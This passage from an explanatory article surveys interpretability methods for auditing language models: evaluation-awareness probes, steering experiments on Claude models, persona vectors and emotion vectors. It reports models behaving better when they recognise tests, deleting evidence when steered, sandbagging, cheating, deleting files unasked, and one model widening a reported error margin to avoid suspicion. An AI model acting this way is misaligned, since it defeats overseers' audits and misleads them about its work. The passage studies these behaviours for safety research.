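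The test used only nine prompts, and the medical version wrote all the example answers that defined the directions. But the heads clearly contribute to the behaviour, and a few of the model's 576 heads produced most of the effect on finance and sports.

Fine-tuning might create the shared direction, or it might use one that already exists, as Ward and colleagues found for backtracking. To test this, Nadaf used a version of Qwen2.5-14B from before it was fine-tuned on harmful advice. The model read the same answers after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as cautious. The activation differences between the two conditions overlapped across four unrelated subjects, including medicine and code, far more than random directions would.

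Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on harmful data. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. This supports the idea that fine-tuning uses something already present in the model. But the model also failed to learn the narrow harmful behaviour it was being trained on, so the intervention may have blocked learning of that behaviour and not just its spread to other subjects.

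## Auditing deployed models with contrast vectors

Before releasing a model, developers put it in invented scenarios where it could benefit from misbehaving. In one, an AI assistant learns that a scan will soon uncover its misconduct, and it has a chance to delete the evidence. A model may behave well only because it recognises the scenario as a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and auditors use contrast vectors to measure and suppress it.

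*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs on one task. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the two rates were 57% and 53%. The results are tentative, as peralice says. An auditor can easily add such a sentence, but removing a suspicion of being tested that the model forms from the details of a scenario takes either more realistic scenarios or a change to the model's activations.

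### Measuring evaluation awareness

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built mean differences for test recognition in Llama 3.3 70B. In one pair, the model reads the same question about whether it knows it is undergoing an evaluation, followed by the letter for "yes" in one case and the letter for "no" in the other. They computed a mean difference for each of six datasets at each of 80 layers and scaled it to length 1. The score of a prompt with $T$ tokens is its average projection:

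$$s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} v \cdot h_t$$

On a published set of test and deployment situations, Nguyen and colleagues' best probe had an AUROC of 0.829, and the one they chose for further work had 0.816. A random direction scored 0.517, prompt length alone 0.584 and a count of special characters 0.598. The probes' scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same situations to pick the best layer for each dataset.

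Nguyen and colleagues then applied the chosen probe to prompts from four collections of deception tests. It classified 37% of the prompts in one collection as tests, and 81%, 94% and 100% in the others. They conclude that these tests may already look artificial to models. However, the probe also gave test-like scores to some real users' mathematics questions that resembled benchmark problems, and the prompts it classified as tests often had more formatting. It may therefore detect the style of benchmark questions rather than the model's recognition that it is being tested.

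Anthropic built a similar probe for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it initially offered only to selected partners. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes the probe as the mean difference in activations between prompts that describe a situation as a test and prompts that describe the same situation without saying so. The probe's scores were noisy and only weakly correlated with a second measure, in which an activation verbalizer described the model's activations just before each response. By this second measure, 7.6% of the model's turns in automated audits showed evaluation awareness, usually without any mention of it in the text, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In transcripts of Anthropic staff using the model for coding, only seven of about 2,700 turns showed awareness by the same measure.

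Anthropic put more trust in cases that both methods flagged. In one, the model played a shopping assistant on a fictional darknet marketplace, and a user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused because of the danger of nuclear proliferation, without mentioning a test, but the verbalizer's description referred to a safety evaluation. Agreement between the methods makes an error less likely, but it doesn't show how many cases both miss. Because the correlation is so weak, at least one method must be missing many cases or raising many false alarms.

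### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

Measuring a model's awareness of being tested doesn't show whether that awareness affects its behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes how Anthropic suppressed this awareness to find out how much of the model's good behaviour depended on it. Without suppression, on 100 invented scenarios that offered an opportunity to misbehave, the model said it might be in a test more than 80% of the time and never took a misaligned action.

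The researchers made four contrast vectors, each by subtracting the activations at the last token of two short prompts:

| Vector | First prompt describes | Second prompt describes |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional or real | a fictional scenario | a real scenario |
| Hypothetical or current | a hypothetical situation | the current situation |
| Testing or conversation | an AI undergoing testing in a simulated conversation | an AI having a conversation with a user |
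| Testing or nothing | an assistant undergoing testing, followed by a greeting | only the greeting |

They then subtracted a multiple of one vector at every token position while the model worked through a scenario. Unlike ablation, this changes an activation even if the activation has no component along the vector. For example, if the vector is $(1, 0)$, subtracting it twice from $(0, 4)$ gives $(-2, 4)$. Subtracting the third vector therefore removes a representation of testing and also pushes the model towards whatever it represents when it is having a conversation with a user.

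The researchers also subtracted ten SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". Four of these were more active on misalignment tests in the final model than in an early version. All 14 vectors made the model mention testing less often. Some also led to misaligned actions, usually in 1–5% of scenarios and at most in 8–9%. Without steering, the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios.

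As a control, Anthropic subtracted ten random SAE features. These reduced talk of testing by a smaller amount and produced no misaligned actions, so the misbehaviour doesn't result from just any disturbance. The control is less convincing for the contrast vectors, which had various lengths, than for the other SAE features, which had the same length as the random ones. In the experiments on activation plateaus, contrast directions also disturbed smaller models much more than SAE directions did, so random SAE features may be too mild a comparison.

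Smaller effects are hard to interpret with only 100 scenarios. A model that misbehaves in 3% of such scenarios has about a 5% chance of not misbehaving in any of the 100, since $0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$. An increase from zero to one or two cases could easily be due to which scenarios the researchers used, while an increase to eight or nine probably isn't.

The effect also depended on the type of scenario. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the unsteered model always mentioned testing. Steering led to misaligned actions in one or a few of these scenarios, while Sonnet 4 took such actions in over 40% of them without steering. In scenarios about financial crime, the model mentioned testing only 10% of the time, and no vector made it misbehave. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to steering, and with some vectors it misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes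 that test recognition explains some but not all of the improvement in behaviour during training.

### What else suppression may change

A contrast vector can mix recognition of a test with something else that affects behaviour. Anthropic gives the example of a vector that averages a direction for test recognition and a direction for ethical conduct. Subtracting it would make the model behave worse even if test recognition had no influence. Anthropic thinks such a mixture is less likely because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour. But if training has taught a model to be careful whenever it is tested, its activations on the word "testing" may already include a tendency towards caution.

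In the scenario about deleting evidence, the unsteered model refused to delete the files and didn't mention a test. After the researchers subtracted the vector for testing or conversation, it said it would be happy to help with the night's tasks, worked through them and deleted the files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic suggests that the unsteered model may have refused partly because it recognized the test without saying so. Anthropic also considers that steering may have made the model take every available action without reflection, or damaged its reasoning. The cheerful opening suggests that pushing the model towards "having a conversation with a user" may also make it more eager to comply.

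Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) describes later experiments with better controls, random vectors that are themselves contrasts between similar sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. The researchers scaled every set of vectors in the same way, to a tenth of the typical length of an activation, and subtracted them. Of four vectors for test recognition, only the one for testing or conversation clearly increased misaligned behaviour in automated audits. The increase was mostly in cooperation with harmful user requests and harmful instructions from whoever had set up the model.

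This pattern fits the vector making the model more compliant, though it doesn't rule out an effect of test recognition. Another explanation, from Anthropic, is that assessing whether a situation is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, because a far-fetched cover story is suspicious whether it comes from a tester or a criminal. If so, suppressing test recognition would make the model look worse in the audit than it would be in real use.

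Other results suggest that steering did not damage the model in general. The steered Opus 4.6 did as well as it had without steering on two sets of practical biology questions, and these results gave no sign that it had been hiding its knowledge. Rates of blackmail, research sabotage, framing people for crimes, flattery and cooperation with attempts to deceive users all stayed near zero.

Suppression can also be incomplete. In the blackmail scenarios, the researchers used an activation oracle to look for unspoken test recognition in 50 tokens sampled from each response, and counted the whole response if the oracle's description of even one token was positive. Steering substantially reduced the measured rate, but it remained fairly high. If the oracle had an independent 2% false-positive rate on each token, it would flag $1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$ of responses with no test recognition. The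 remaining rate is therefore hard to interpret, but the reduction is more informative because the criterion was the same with and without steering.

For an early version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic computed three contrast vectors, averaging each over many automatically written pairs of prompts rather than using a single pair. The vectors contrasted agents that recognise a test with agents that don't, monitored outputs with unmonitored ones, and agents that change their behaviour when observed with agents that don't. Subtracting any of the three moderately increased misaligned behaviour, again mostly cooperation with misuse. Scores for deceiving users rose slightly, but no conversation scored above 4 out of 10. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without it.

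Three differently built vectors had similar effects, which is better evidence than a result from one pair of sentences. However, the third contrast describes an agent that behaves differently when nobody is watching, which is a form of misconduct. So Anthropic's earlier argument that the prompts don't refer to good or bad behaviour doesn't apply to this vector.

### Tests with a known answer

Nobody knows how a commercial model would behave if it were certain that a situation was real, so there is nothing to check its steered behaviour against. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) got around this by training a model to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) when it thought it was being tested but not in ordinary use. A contrast vector taken from the model before this training made the trained model write code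 as it would in ordinary use, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. The vector couldn't have contained the later habit of adding type hints, so this is good evidence that suppression can work as intended. Type hints are morally neutral, though, so the experiment can't show whether the same kind of vector also weakens a model's caution about harmful requests.

Nguyen and colleagues had less success with sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Llama 3.3 70B answered 58.6% of 1,000 questions about hazardous knowledge correctly, and 15.6% after an instruction to underperform. They measured how much of the gap an intervention closed:

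$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy after the intervention} - 15.6}{58.6 - 15.6}$$

Steering with the test-recognition probes recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, or about two percentage points. Telling the model in the prompt that it was in deployment recovered 83%. The best SAE feature recovered 25%, but a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered almost 22%, so even the 25% result is weak evidence about test recognition.

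Evaluation-awareness vectors may still be useful for finding hidden abilities despite this failure. The model underperformed because it was instructed to in the prompt, and it could follow that instruction whether or not it detected a test. A better experiment would use a model that spontaneously underperforms when it detects a test.

### Practice in late 2026

More recent audits emphasise measurement. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. For that system card, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed audit transcripts, and a judge scored them from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that internal signs that the model recognised a test were connected to a specific choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

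cheema objects that these figures don't say how the recognition changed the model's choices, or by how much. A model might become more careful, or just point out that the scenario looks artificial. Steering experiments like those on the earlier models are one way to estimate this, despite their confounds. The stakes are considerable, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes among the limitations of its case that its models are safe.

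### Persona vectors

Auditors also want to follow traits that no single scenario would reveal, such as a growing tendency to flatter. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) automated the construction of a contrast for any trait that a user can describe in words. The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model reads the description and writes five pairs of instructions, one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it. It also writes 40 questions likely to bring the trait out, and a guide for scoring answers from 0 to 100.
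2. The model under study answers half of the questions under each instruction. The other half is kept for testing.
3. A second language model scores the answers. Only answers that score above 50 under the encouraging instruction, or below 50 under the discouraging one, go into the contrast.
4. The persona vector is the mean difference between the two groups, with each answer's activations averaged over its tokens.

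The third step matters because a model may ignore an instruction to be malicious. Without this step, the vector would partly represent the difference between two instructions that had no effect on the answers.

Chen and colleagues tested vectors for malice, flattery and making up facts in 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen and Llama. They projected the activation at a prompt's last token onto each vector, and the result predicted how strongly the answer would show the trait, with correlations of 0.75–0.83. An auditor could therefore spot a problem before the model writes anything. But much of the correlation came from large differences between prompts that encouraged a trait and prompts that discouraged it. The prediction was weaker among prompts of the same type, and an auditor watching ordinary conversations would need to detect those smaller differences.

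They also fine-tuned the models on various datasets, some with malicious or flattering answers and others with mistakes in medicine, code or mathematics. Models whose activations moved further along a persona vector during fine-tuning showed the corresponding trait more strongly afterwards, with correlations of 0.76–0.97. Shifts along the vectors for other traits also correlated with the trait, at 0.34–0.86. The vectors are therefore only partly specific to their traits, perhaps because the same harmful data often strengthened several traits.

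To predict the shift before training, they compared each answer $y_i$ in the training data with the answer $y_i'$ that the model would have given to the same question $x_i$:

$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[h(x_i, y_i) - h(x_i, y_i')\big] \cdot \hat v$$

Here $h$ is the average activation over the answer and $\hat v$ is the persona vector scaled to length 1. Suppose the answers in one dataset have an average projection of 5 on the flattery vector, and the model's own answers to the same questions also average 5. Training on that dataset should change little. A second dataset with an average of 3 is more worrying if the model's own answers to its questions average 0.

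This measure predicted which datasets would strengthen a trait and picked out risky examples within large collections of real conversations. Examples of romantic role-play scored high for flattery, and answers to vague questions scored high for making up facts. A person looking for flattery might not have thought to check the role-play. The main drawback is the compute required, because the model has to generate its own answer to every question in the dataset. The correlations may also be lower for typical data, since the researchers deliberately made mild and severe versions of their test datasets.

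Anthropic used persona vectors in its audit of Mythos Preview to study the model's destructive actions, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked it to delete. The researchers cut off real coding sessions just before such an action and let the model continue with different vectors added. Vectors for perfectionist, cautious or analytical traits made the model deliberate more and act destructively less often. These traits were also more active in the finished model than in the version not yet trained as an assistant.

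### Emotion vectors

The same experiments also tested emotion vectors, whose effects were less expected. Adding vectors for feeling peaceful or relaxed made Mythos Preview deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. Without steering, positive emotion vectors were also more active before a destructive action than before the model stopped to think, and negative ones were less active.

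The method comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, and the researchers contrasted its activations on the stories to get a vector for each emotion. The vectors are arranged roughly as psychologists arrange human emotions, with one axis running from unpleasant to pleasant and another from calm to excited. A vector becomes active when its emotion is relevant to what the model is processing, whether the emotion belongs to a fictional character, the user or the assistant.

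Steering with some of these vectors changed how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated on tasks. Adding the desperation vector increased cheating, although the model's text stayed composed. Subtracting the calm vector also increased cheating, but the text became agitated, with outbursts in capital letters and open statements that the model was going to cheat. Calm thus seems to reduce cheating in Sonnet 4.5, while peacefulness encourages destructive actions in another model. These results don't conflict, because they concern different behaviours in different models, but they are a reason not to assume that a calmer model is safer.

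Sofroniew and colleagues say the vectors represent "functional emotions", meaning that internal representations of emotion concepts produce behaviour modelled on that of emotional people. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that another explanation fits the results equally well. The model may represent features of its situation, such as how many options it has left, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. Because people describe such situations in emotional language, the emotion vectors would pick up these features without driving the behaviour themselves.

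The disagreement is about a confound. If desperate characters in the stories always have few options left, the desperation vector contains both properties, and steering with it can't show which one made the model cheat. Stories about people who stay calm in hopeless situations, or who despair despite having many options, would help separate the two properties.

Peiris points to several results that seem to fit better if the vectors represent situations rather than emotions. Mythos Preview's desperation signal rose while the model was failing at a task and fell once it found a way to finish, even by cheating. When the model tried to prove something unprovable, the hope and satisfaction signals rose as it presented an incorrect proof. In tests of which tasks the model prefers, its choices correlated consistently with the calm-to-excited axis but not with the unpleasant-to-pleasant axis.

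None of this is decisive. People also feel relief when they find a dishonest way out, and satisfaction with a proof whose error they haven't noticed. Peiris objects that an account is hard to refute if it allows a different emotion for each kind of misbehaviour, but an account that allows a different situation for each kind is also hard to refute.

Peiris proposes a test that Anthropic could run on episodes it has already recorded. In one, Mythos Preview accidentally saw the answer to a task, then reported a wider margin of error than necessary so that its result wouldn't look suspicious. SAE features for avoiding suspicion and for manipulation were active, but the system card includes no readings from the emotion vectors. If those readings did not rise, monitoring emotion vectors would miss at least this kind of concealment. That would matter for safety regardless of which explanation of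 the other episodes is right.

In its assessment of the model's welfare, Anthropic asked the model 450 questions about its circumstances, such as how it felt about a conversation ending, and took readings from emotion vectors just before the answers. The average reading for sadness was 0.014, and it was 0.043 higher when a user expressed distress. Anthropic warns that the vectors respond to any character in the text and reflect the immediate context more than a lasting state. It doesn't treat the readings as evidence for or against subjective experience.
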